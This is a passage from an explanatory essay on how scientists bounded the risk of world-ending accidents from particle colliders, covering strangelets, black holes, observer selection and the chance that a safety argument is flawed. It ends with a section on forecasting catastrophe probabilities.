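So after a clean year, she has even odds of another. Littlewood and Strigini considered adding other evidence, such as good engineering practice and the program's structure. This evidence raised the reliability that engineers could demonstrate, but to nowhere near one failure in a billion hours. They advised engineers to design on the understanding that nobody at the time could demonstrate such reliability, even though a program might have it.

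### Strangelets and the Moon

Physicists faced a much larger version of the problem in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, the alarm began when the physicist Frank Wilczek replied to a published question about black holes. He dismissed that concern but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that such a machine might produce strangelets. Although he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", the press took up the story, and Brookhaven's director asked him and three other physicists for a report.

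Ordinary nuclei are built from two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks, and some theorists suspected that large strangelets might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in the wall of the collider. A negatively charged one would attract a nucleus, absorb it and become positive. It might then capture electrons until it was negative again, and absorb another nucleus. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) calculated that a strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might grow into a ball about 100 metres in radius with roughly the mass of the planet.

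The four physicists, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, published a revised version of their report as *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They could think of ways for a strangelet's growth to stop, but knew of "no absolute barrier" to it. They therefore could not use the method that had worked for the atmosphere, which was to show that losses always exceed gains. Instead, they had to argue that the collider would never make a dangerous strangelet.

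Jaffe and colleagues argued mainly from theory. Strangelets would be cold and fragile, and a collision at RHIC is so hot that making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Extrapolating generously from earlier experiments, they put the chance of producing a typical dangerous strangelet during RHIC's lifetime at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. This is a point estimate, and its reliability depends on the model used to produce it.

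Laboratory data could not usefully bound the risk. Searches at earlier accelerators had found no strangelets in up to a billion collisions, but RHIC would make about 200 billion in ten years. Jaffe and colleagues therefore turned to evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, and its soil contains iron. Over five billion years, iron nuclei have collided there about 10²⁸ times at the energies of Brookhaven's previous accelerator. If any of these collisions had produced a strangelet that survived and grew, the Moon would now be strange matter.

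A strangelet made on the Moon would be less likely to survive than one made in the collider. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so some of the debris may be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the debris flies forward at great speed, and a strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei before it stopped. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the Moon's record counts for only a millionth as much. The bound is then the number of collisions at RHIC divided by the effective number on the Moon:

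(2 × 10¹¹) / (10²⁸ × 10⁻⁶) = 2 × 10⁻¹¹

This is the probability of disaster over the collider's ten-year life. A second version of the calculation uses collisions more like those at RHIC and counts all very heavy nuclei in cosmic rays as "gold".

| Collisions counted on the Moon | Number in five billion years | Upper bound on disaster at RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
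| "Gold" on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1, or no bound at all |

As the collisions become more like RHIC's, there are fewer of them and the bound gets weaker. None of the rows involves gold striking gold, which is what RHIC does, because the Moon has too little gold for a useful comparison.

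Dar and colleagues made a more pessimistic assumption about speed, that strangelets form only at rest relative to the centre of the collision. If that were so, every strangelet made on the Moon would break up, and the Moon's survival would not show that colliders are safe. They therefore used the rare cosmic rays that collide head-on in space with nearly equal energies, as particles do in a collider.

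Let *p* now be the chance that a single collision at RHIC makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that in ten billion years such encounters would have left 10⁻⁴¹*p* strangelets in each cubic centimetre of a galaxy. The gas that forms a star like the Sun comes from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so the average star would have swept up 10¹⁶*p* strangelets. A star that turned into strange matter would probably explode much like a supernova. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars and fewer than five supernovae every thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half. So *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹, and the risk from ten years of RHIC below 2 × 10⁻⁸. For a strangelet that consumed the Earth slowly, over as much as a billion years, the bound was a hundred times weaker.

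Jaffe and colleagues thought this was far too cautious. They counted iron nuclei at lower energies, which lowered the supernova bound to about 10⁻²¹. Their lunar bounds ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1. The figures differed because the physicists made different assumptions about which natural collisions resembled RHIC's, not because anyone disputed the astronomical observations.

### Kent's objections

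The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected to how both groups had interpreted their bounds. A bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it, and Kent accepted that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was right. But he argued that anyone relying on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were known to be that high.

The bound of 2 in 100 million does badly on this test. With about six billion people alive at the time, it permits an expected 120 deaths (6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁻⁸), and the weakest of the three usable lunar bounds permits 60,000. Kent thought that clearly nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He also argued that society should treat a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as the certain deaths of the same expected number of people. De Rújula, who led the safety panel at the European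 laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent did so to show how much harm the evidence had not ruled out, though it would have been a mistake if he had been forecasting deaths.

Kent then compared the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million. Kent assumed that a typical accident under this policy would kill five people. A disaster that killed six billion would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent policy would require its probability to be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Dar and colleagues' main bound, spread over ten years, is about two million times higher than 10⁻¹⁵. Kent's figure leaves out future generations. When he included them, on the rough assumption that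 humanity might last a billion years, it fell to 10⁻²² a year.

Kent acknowledged that the benefits of an experiment might justify a somewhat larger risk than his standards allow, though they could not make the risk negligible. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven favoured comparing the bounds with the natural risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, perhaps one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. He answered the complaint that his standards would halt research by saying that physicists could have lowered the bounds substantially with more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments.

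After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven physicists removed two claims that they had made in the first version of their report. They had written that Dar and colleagues' bound was 100 million times lower than safety required, but a risk that much higher than the bound would have made the destruction of the Earth likely within about five years. They had also described lunar bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". In the revision, they declined to say what level of risk was acceptable and conceded that no bound drawn from nature could rule out a sufficiently contrived strangelet. They still maintained that theory alone excluded a disaster. Kent considered the revision scientifically adequate, but he understood that the government had approved RHIC partly on the strength of the first version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version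 in April 2003.

Dar and colleagues had made a related mistake when they wrote that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If *p* were exactly at their limit, the collider would make one dangerous strangelet on average in that time. The chance of making at least one would be 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

The lunar bounds have the same weakness. In a note added in 2015, Kent pointed out that they assume a strangelet rate at which the Moon would have suffered one catastrophe on average. At that rate the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size. The rule of three uses an average of three failures, which would leave a 5% chance of survival. By the usual 95% standard, the lunar bounds should be three times higher than published.

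Kent also guessed that the Brookhaven group had been misled by how unlikely the Moon's survival would be if a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain. The Moon would then have suffered at least 10,000 catastrophes on average, and its chance of surviving would be about e^(−10,000), which seems small enough to leave room for any safety margin. But if the probability of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the exponent would change from −10,000 to −1, and the Moon's survival would be unremarkable.

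### Black holes and dense stars

CERN faced similar fears before it opened the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), this time mainly about black holes. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC could not make one, but some speculative theories include extra dimensions of space that make gravity strong enough over tiny distances for colliding protons to form microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, which no experiment has yet been sensitive enough to detect directly. The safety question was what would happen if they did not evaporate.

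Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that cosmic-ray collisions had already matched about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and 10³¹ across the visible universe. They acknowledged that black holes made by cosmic rays would move very fast, while some made at the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. Most black holes made by cosmic rays would start with an electric charge, which would cause them to stop inside the Earth. Neutral ones could pass straight through, so the Earth's survival is no evidence that neutral black holes are harmless.

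Giddings and Mangano (2008) give the detailed answer in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They suppose that black holes could be stable and neutral, though they know of no consistent theory that allows this. They then consider two ranges for the distance at which gravity changes from its strong, extra-dimensional form to the familiar one. If this crossover distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to consume the planet before the Sun died. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of ordinary stars, that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so every crossover distance falls into at least one.

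Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star, so that any error would make the danger look greater. They also assumed that most high-energy cosmic rays are heavy nuclei, which produce fewer black holes than protons do, although the evidence was pointing towards protons. With six dimensions of space and time, a black hole might consume the Earth in tens of thousands of years, but it would also destroy a white dwarf quickly. With seven dimensions, a massive white dwarf would last at most about 80 million years after capturing a black hole. Giddings and Mangano list several massive white dwarfs older than this, including one about 2.5 billion years old, though another measurement suggests that this one has a lower mass than they assumed.

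Giddings and Mangano had to choose stars with weak magnetic fields, because a strong field drains energy from cosmic rays before they reach the star. This was a serious problem for neutron stars, which are even denser but strongly magnetic. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit an ordinary companion star. Cosmic rays could strike the companion and make neutral black holes, which would then cross to the neutron star unaffected by its field. They treated this argument only as additional evidence, because it depends more on how many protons the cosmic rays contain. They concluded that such black holes posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

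This argument leaves less room for a small remaining risk than the strangelet bounds did. Nobody could calculate how often a collision would make a strangelet, so the absence of past disasters could only limit the rate. The theories that permit black holes at the LHC also predict roughly how often cosmic rays would make them. In the five-dimensional case, a white dwarf would acquire a black hole every few thousand years even on pessimistic assumptions. A white dwarf that had survived for a billion years would have acquired hundreds of thousands of them, so luck could not explain its survival if they were dangerous. The physics or the calculation could still be wrong, and the probability of that has to be judged separately.

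### What survivors would see

The absence of past disasters is weaker evidence of low risk if nobody would be here to look back on one, an effect called observer selection. Anyone who looks back over the Earth's history will find that nothing has destroyed it, whether such disasters are common or rare.

The problem is most serious for vacuum decay, in which a high-energy collision would shift empty space into a state of lower energy. The change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Jaffe and colleagues cite a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number bounds the risk at 2 × 10⁻³⁶. But if any of those earlier collisions had caused vacuum decay, we would not exist to observe it.

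Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that people could have observed whether or not a disaster had happened. If Mars or Neptune had turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, astronomers would still detect its gravity but would see that it was no longer an ordinary planet. The same is true of planets around other stars, and of stars more than ten billion years old. The supernova bound also uses evidence of this kind, since people can survive an explosion in another galaxy. The Moon's survival is less reliable evidence. Dar and colleagues thought that a planet turning into strange matter might explode like a small supernova, and an exploding Moon might have left no observers on Earth.

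None of this helps with vacuum decay, because its effects would arrive at the same moment as the light from the event. For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the fact that the Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If regions of space are destroyed at random, once every τ years on average, the chance that a region lasts until time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ). If τ is short, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this reasoning with a model of when habitable planets form and concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They took natural collisions to be at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to cause a disaster, and so put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year, which they called "reassuringly small".

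In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent disputed nearly every step of Tegmark and Bostrom's argument. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after it has formed. If such disasters strike at a constant rate, planets that formed early and planets that formed late are equally likely to survive their first 4.6 billion years, so the formation date cannot be used to infer the rate. The argument works only for disasters that would also have prevented the planet from forming. Vacuum decay is one such disaster, and Tegmark and Bostrom needed the argument most for that case. Kent's other objections apply to vacuum decay too. Under Jaffe and colleagues' most cautious assumptions, natural disasters might be only ten times as likely as accelerator disasters, and Kent did not find a 10⁻¹² annual probability of the Earth's destruction reassuring.

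Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that could wipe out observers, such as large asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, because the worst histories leave nobody alive to record them. They called these hidden histories the anthropic shadow.

A simple model shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an eruption before each generation, and half of all eruptions end life for good. Each time, a lineage has an 80% chance of no eruption, a 10% chance of an eruption it survives and a 10% chance of extinction. Survivors will find that eruptions came before about 10/90, or 11%, of their past generations, although the true rate is 20%. They should apparently correct their estimate upwards.

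Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that they should not, because their survival is itself evidence of a low rate. After 100 generations, a lineage facing a 20% eruption rate would have had a 0.003% chance of surviving. At an 11% rate the chance would have been about 0.3%, more than a hundred times higher. The whole record, of 11 survivable eruptions, 89 quiet generations and no extinction, has a probability proportional to

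(*p*/2)¹¹ × (1 − *p*)⁸⁹

where *p* is the eruption rate. This is highest when *p* is 11%, the rate that the survivors observed. The correction for survivorship and the evidence from survival cancel out. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on an online forum, also defends the ordinary estimate, though its author admits to a high chance of having missed something.

The disagreement is over whether people may treat their own existence as evidence, which Thomas illustrates with a comparison. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their age is little evidence about the diet, because he would have found some centenarians in any case. If he instead picks ten young people on the diet at random and all of them live to 100, their survival is much better evidence. Those who believe in the anthropic shadow think humanity is like the first group, since in a large enough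 universe somebody would have survived to ask the question. Thomas's calculation treats humanity more like the second. His argument seems stronger for a record like that of the eruptions, but an analyst who uses distant stars does not have to settle this disagreement.

### Whether the old trials resemble the new one

A bound of this kind is valid only if the past trials were at least as likely as the new activity to cause the disaster. A software test counts only if the program receives the same kinds of input as it will in use. Three billion hours of level flight without a failure would reveal little about how flight software behaves in a storm. The fuel laboratory faced the same problem when it generalized from small samples to a one-tonne block.

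In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and looked for differences between natural collisions and those at RHIC that could undermine the bounds. If only collisions between very heavy nuclei make dangerous strangelets, iron collisions on the Moon are irrelevant, whatever speed the strangelets have. The supernova bound fails if strangelets last long enough to start growing in a laboratory wall but not for the millions of years it takes a star to form. It also fails if they become harmless after absorbing hydrogen, the main gas in space, but grow when they meet the heavier nuclei found on Earth. Kent did not think any of this likely. He argued that a bound of one in a billion is believable only if the chance of such a difference is also about one in a billion or less, which neither group had shown.

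Jaffe and colleagues answered that no bound can hold against unlimited pessimism, because a determined critic can always invent a difference between natural collisions and those in a collider. That is true, but it means the lunar and supernova bounds also depend on theory. A physicist who trusts theory enough to treat iron collisions as equivalent to gold collisions may already trust it enough to dismiss strangelets without the lunar evidence.

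Experiments can test some of these assumptions. By 2008 RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size. Ellis and colleagues reported that the model describing the particles from gold collisions also worked for copper, which supported the use of iron as a stand-in. The particles also had at least as wide a spread of speeds as the lunar argument required. Dar and colleagues had warned that the safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller for the LHC's collisions between lead nuclei than for RHIC, because so few cosmic rays reach the energy needed. Their method would give a weaker bound of about one in a thousand for ten years. Ellis and colleagues relied instead on evidence that strangelets become harder to make as collision energy rises, which would make the earlier, lower-energy collisions more dangerous.

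Some new hazards have no natural counterpart. Tegmark and Bostrom excluded engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology from their result because these dangers arise only after people develop the technology, so the survival of planets and stars puts no bound on the risk from them.

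## The chance that a safety argument is wrong

The bounds on strangelets and black holes hold only if the arguments behind them are sound. An argument failure occurs when a flaw in a safety argument's theory, model or calculation leaves its conclusion unsupported. When the estimated probability of a disaster is extremely low, most of the remaining risk can come from the chance of an argument failure.

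### From one in a billion to one in a million

Suppose a report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that readers should not adopt this number as it stands. It is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and among a billion arguments that look watertight, many will have hidden flaws. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the total probability is

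P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X|A), and the reader has to judge the rest. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. They also suppose that the catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument were flawed, again one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

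The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Refining the report's estimate to one in a trillion would lower the total by only 0.1%. An argument that a disaster is "completely impossible", as Batzel wrote of igniting the atmosphere, sets P(X|A) to zero but does not change the second term.

The correction matters only when the reported probability is very small. If the reported risk were 10%, the same doubts would hardly change it. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but when the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher.

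Engineers had already applied the same formula to safety-critical software (Bloomfield and Littlewood 2004, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*). In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) considered a system with a claimed failure rate of one in a billion uses. An assessor who is 99% confident in the claim, and sure that the rate is no worse than one in a thousand if the claim is wrong, should believe an upper bound of about one in 100,000. Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where thorough assessments were badly wrong.

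### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide argument failures into three kinds. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity. She then builds a model, deciding for example which planets to include, and finally calculates the asteroid's path. Her theory and model need only be adequate for the purpose, so Newton's theory will often do even though Einstein's is more accurate. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct, then

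P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

This assumes that calculation errors are independent of whether the theory and the model are adequate. The model's term depends on the theory because a model built on an inadequate theory is likely to be inadequate too.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was flawed. He calculated from the flow of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but he could not account for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered.

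The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in March 1954, understood the relevant theory but used an inadequate model. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Pessimistic assumptions about the reactions in a model, like those in the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere, do not protect against a reaction that the model leaves out.

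A calculation error destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. One piece of software produced results in imperial units, and another read them as metric.

The frequency of such failures is harder to estimate. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. They judge from the hospital studies that a one in a thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable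 for risk assessors.

None of these rates applies directly to a physicist's safety report. Most of the errors in the two journals came from rounding or copying, which need not overturn a conclusion. But a long argument can go wrong in many places. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their bound on the strangelet risk, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of failing. If the chance of disaster given a failed argument were more than about seven in a million, the error term would exceed their bound of 2 in 100 million.

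The same arithmetic applies to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined a fragment of such an argument with just seven parts. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, an assessor would have to be about 99.3% confident in each part, which the paper describes as very hard to achieve.

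### Applying the formula to the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues used the formula to ask how reliable the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would have to be. They counted the destruction of the Earth as at least as bad as the deaths of 6.5 billion people, the world population at the time. If society would accept a risk of 1,000 expected deaths, the product of P(not A) and P(X|not A) would have to be below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which they considered generous, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume this without a substantive argument.

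They concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final, and that a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics should examine the terms the report had left out. They did not conclude that the collider was dangerous.

To show that experts' arguments do fail, they pointed out that Brookhaven's collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety analysis ignored observer selection. This example is weaker than it looks, because the flaw did not mean that the danger was any greater. The supernova bound on strangelets did not depend on the Earth's survival, and Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected bound was lower than the one that Dar and colleagues had published.

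The debate about black holes offers better evidence. Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists found that the LHC might. CERN's 2003 safety report then relied on the black holes evaporating through Hawking radiation, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned whether they would. CERN commissioned new work, which led to the 2008 paper by Giddings and Mangano.

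Johnson suspects that physicists sought support for a conclusion they had already reached. All five members of CERN's safety group came from its own theory division, and one of them later called the result of such reviews a "foregone conclusion". A more charitable reading is that physicists took criticism seriously and replaced weak arguments with stronger ones. Either way, problems emerged with two successive arguments within five years, so a failure rate as low as one in a thousand would be hard to defend for arguments of this kind.

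Johnson also reports a talk in which Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. The difference between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ has no practical importance for anyone who thinks there is even a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed.

### How a second argument helps

If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, and they fail independently, both will fail only one time in a million. But suppose a tenth of each argument's failures come from a flaw they share. That flaw makes both fail one time in 10,000, and the chance that both fail for separate reasons is less than one in a million. The second argument therefore reduces the chance of failure about tenfold instead of a thousandfold. A third argument with the same flaw would hardly reduce it further.

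Bloomfield and Littlewood worked through examples for a claim that a program fails less than once in a thousand uses. A set of clean tests would justify 90% confidence in the claim if the assumptions behind the tests were true, but there is a 10% chance that they are false. A mathematical proof would justify complete confidence if its assumptions were true, but there is also a 10% chance that they are false. The table gives the lowest confidence that each combination supports.

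| Evidence for the claim | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| One set of tests | 81% |
| Two sets of tests, with a 5% chance that both sets of assumptions are false | 85.5% |
| Two sets of tests, with a 1% chance that both are false | 89.1% |
| One proof | 90% |
| One set of tests and one proof, with independent assumptions | 98.1% |

Part of the advantage of combining tests with a proof comes from the cautious assumption that two valid sets of tests justify no more confidence than one. The rest comes from a proof not having the statistical uncertainty of testing.

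Bloomfield and Littlewood doubted that the assumptions would often be independent in practice. An engineer who learns that her tests did not represent real use understands the system less well than she thought, so she should also trust her formal specification less. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cited research showing that physicists were overconfident about their measurements of physical constants for more than a century, even though laboratories around the world were checking each other's work.

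Reviewers can all miss the same mistake too. When one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test in 2007, the director of the laboratory that built it said the engineers had missed "some very simple balance of forces". Johnson notes that four engineering reviews had missed it as well.

The number of reviewers therefore matters less than whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. A second team that repeats a calculation from the same model will probably catch an arithmetic error but not a reaction that the model omits. To guard against that, the team needs its own model or a direct experiment. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives similar advice about equipment. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) lists different working principles, design teams, manufacturers and physical methods as ways to stop one cause from disabling several safety systems.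 Ord and colleagues recommend that one team attempt an objective assessment while another tries to demonstrate a danger, and that each criticise the other's work.

The fuel laboratory has two arguments that look different, its clean tests and its calculation of the critical purity. Suppose the chemists use one gauge both to check that the small samples are as pure as the big block and to measure the purity of the fuel from the production line. If the gauge reads low for the purest fuel, both arguments could fail together. A second gauge that works on another principle would then be more useful than another hundred tests.

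A second argument can even reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a program supported by both testing and a formal proof. In one plausible example, adding the second argument cut the doubt to a third of its previous level. In others, an entirely favourable second argument left an expert less confident than before. This can happen because surprisingly clean results can suggest that whoever checks the test results cannot recognise a failure. If the checker and the proof rely on the same specification, the expert then has reason to doubt the proof as well.

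Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano's paper because its arguments back each other up. The evidence from white dwarfs matters only if black holes neither evaporate nor keep their electric charge. The arguments about evaporation and charge rest on closely related theory, so a physicist who learned that black holes do not evaporate should also doubt her beliefs about their charge. The argument from white dwarfs is more independent because it uses observations of stars, though it still depends on a theory of how a black hole grows.

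### Is the correction too large?

The weakest point in Ord and colleagues' case is the value of P(X|not A). If someone found a mistake in the LHC's safety report, most physicists would still think it extremely unlikely that the collider would destroy the Earth. The mistake might be harmless, or the collider might be safe for reasons that aren't in the report. A disaster would also require several speculative ideas about black holes to be true at once. A figure far below 0.15% therefore seems defensible.

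However, the reasons for choosing a low figure are also an argument that can fail. Suppose a physicist has background reasons for thinking a disaster practically impossible, but if the report is flawed, there is a 1% chance that those reasons are wrong too. If both fail, she would put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand, so P(X|not A) is about one in 100,000. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the total chance of disaster is about one in 100 million. That is a hundred times lower than in Ord and colleagues' example, but still ten times higher than the report's figure.

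Others have worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply does not apply to the collider, because physicists had described specific mechanisms by which it might cause a disaster. The method does not cast doubt on every small probability, however. Lottery organisers can rely on odds of one in many millions because the theory is simple and there have been many draws.

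The added terms are partly guesses, but using the report's figure unchanged assumes that the second term is negligible, which is also a guess. Ord and colleagues mostly work out how small the terms would have to be for the risk to be acceptable, rather than defend exact values. They also apply the method to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take the report at face value, the estimate would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

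Bishop and colleagues suggest replacing some of the guesswork with data by having companies and regulators study how often past safety claims proved wrong, and by how much. This should work well for aircraft, which have a long record of certified designs and later corrections. Far fewer safety reports exist on planetary disasters, so their readers have to use failure rates from other fields.

### Standards stricter than one argument can meet

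An exclusion standard can be so strict that no single argument could meet it. Suppose an argument, if sound, shows that the probability of failure is at most *y*, and there is a chance *x* that it is unsound. An assessor who knows nothing about what happens in that case has to allow for certain failure. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, show that the bound is then

*x* + *y* − *xy*

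Both *x* and *y* must therefore be smaller than the standard. An expert with an argument for one in 10,000 needs to be 99.91% confident in it to meet a standard of one in a thousand. A standard of one in 100,000 requires more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues thought it unlikely that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) allows for the chance that a safety argument is wrong by limiting the reliability that operators should claim. Several copies of a safety system can all fail from one cause, and operators should not generally claim that this will happen less than once in 100,000 demands. ONR describes this figure as the best limit that current data and methods could support for a simple system. If a plant needs better reliability, the operator should provide at least two independent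 safety measures.

An assessor need not assume the worst case if there is a separate reason to think that failure would be unlikely even if the main argument were wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, calls this a backup claim. He imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one in ten million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10% have a one in a hundred chance. A passenger on a new model then faces up to about a one in a thousand chance of an accident per flight. If engineers could show that even the bad models have an accident no more than once in 10,000 flights, that upper limit would fall to about one in 100,000.

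The fuel laboratory could use its clean tests in this way. Suppose the chemists measure the missing constant and find that their production line can't reach the critical purity, but there is a one in a thousand chance that this argument is flawed. On its own it cannot meet the safety office's standard of one in a million, however precise the measurement. The 300 clean tests put the risk below 1% if the argument fails, which brings the total down to about one in 100,000. With 3,000 clean tests it would be about one in a million, whereas the laboratory would need three million tests without the measurement. (This treats the 95% bound as if it were certain, and assumes that a large block behaves like a small sample.)

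As a new aircraft operates safely, doubts about its original safety argument gradually matter less. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if assessors are 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, about 1,000 uses without an accident would justify a bound of one in 10,000 on the chance of failure per use. Nobody can build up such a record for an experiment whose first failure would destroy the Earth.

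Kent's standard for colliders, a probability of disaster well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, is much harder to meet. If nobody could say how likely a disaster would be once every safety argument had failed, meeting the standard would take more than five fully independent arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing. If the arguments shared even a tenth of their failures, the upper bound on the probability of disaster could not fall below one in 10,000, however many arguments were added. Anyone who believes that a collider meets Kent's standard is therefore relying mainly on the judgement that a disaster would be extraordinarily unlikely even if all the published safety arguments were wrong.

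## Forecasting the probability of catastrophe

The judgment that a disaster would be extraordinarily unlikely even if every safety argument were wrong is a forecast. Forecasters can estimate such probabilities in several ways. Their methods for checking their estimates work well for ordinary events but badly for rare ones.

### Where the numbers come from

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in similar past cases. The similar cases are called the reference class. For example, an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city.

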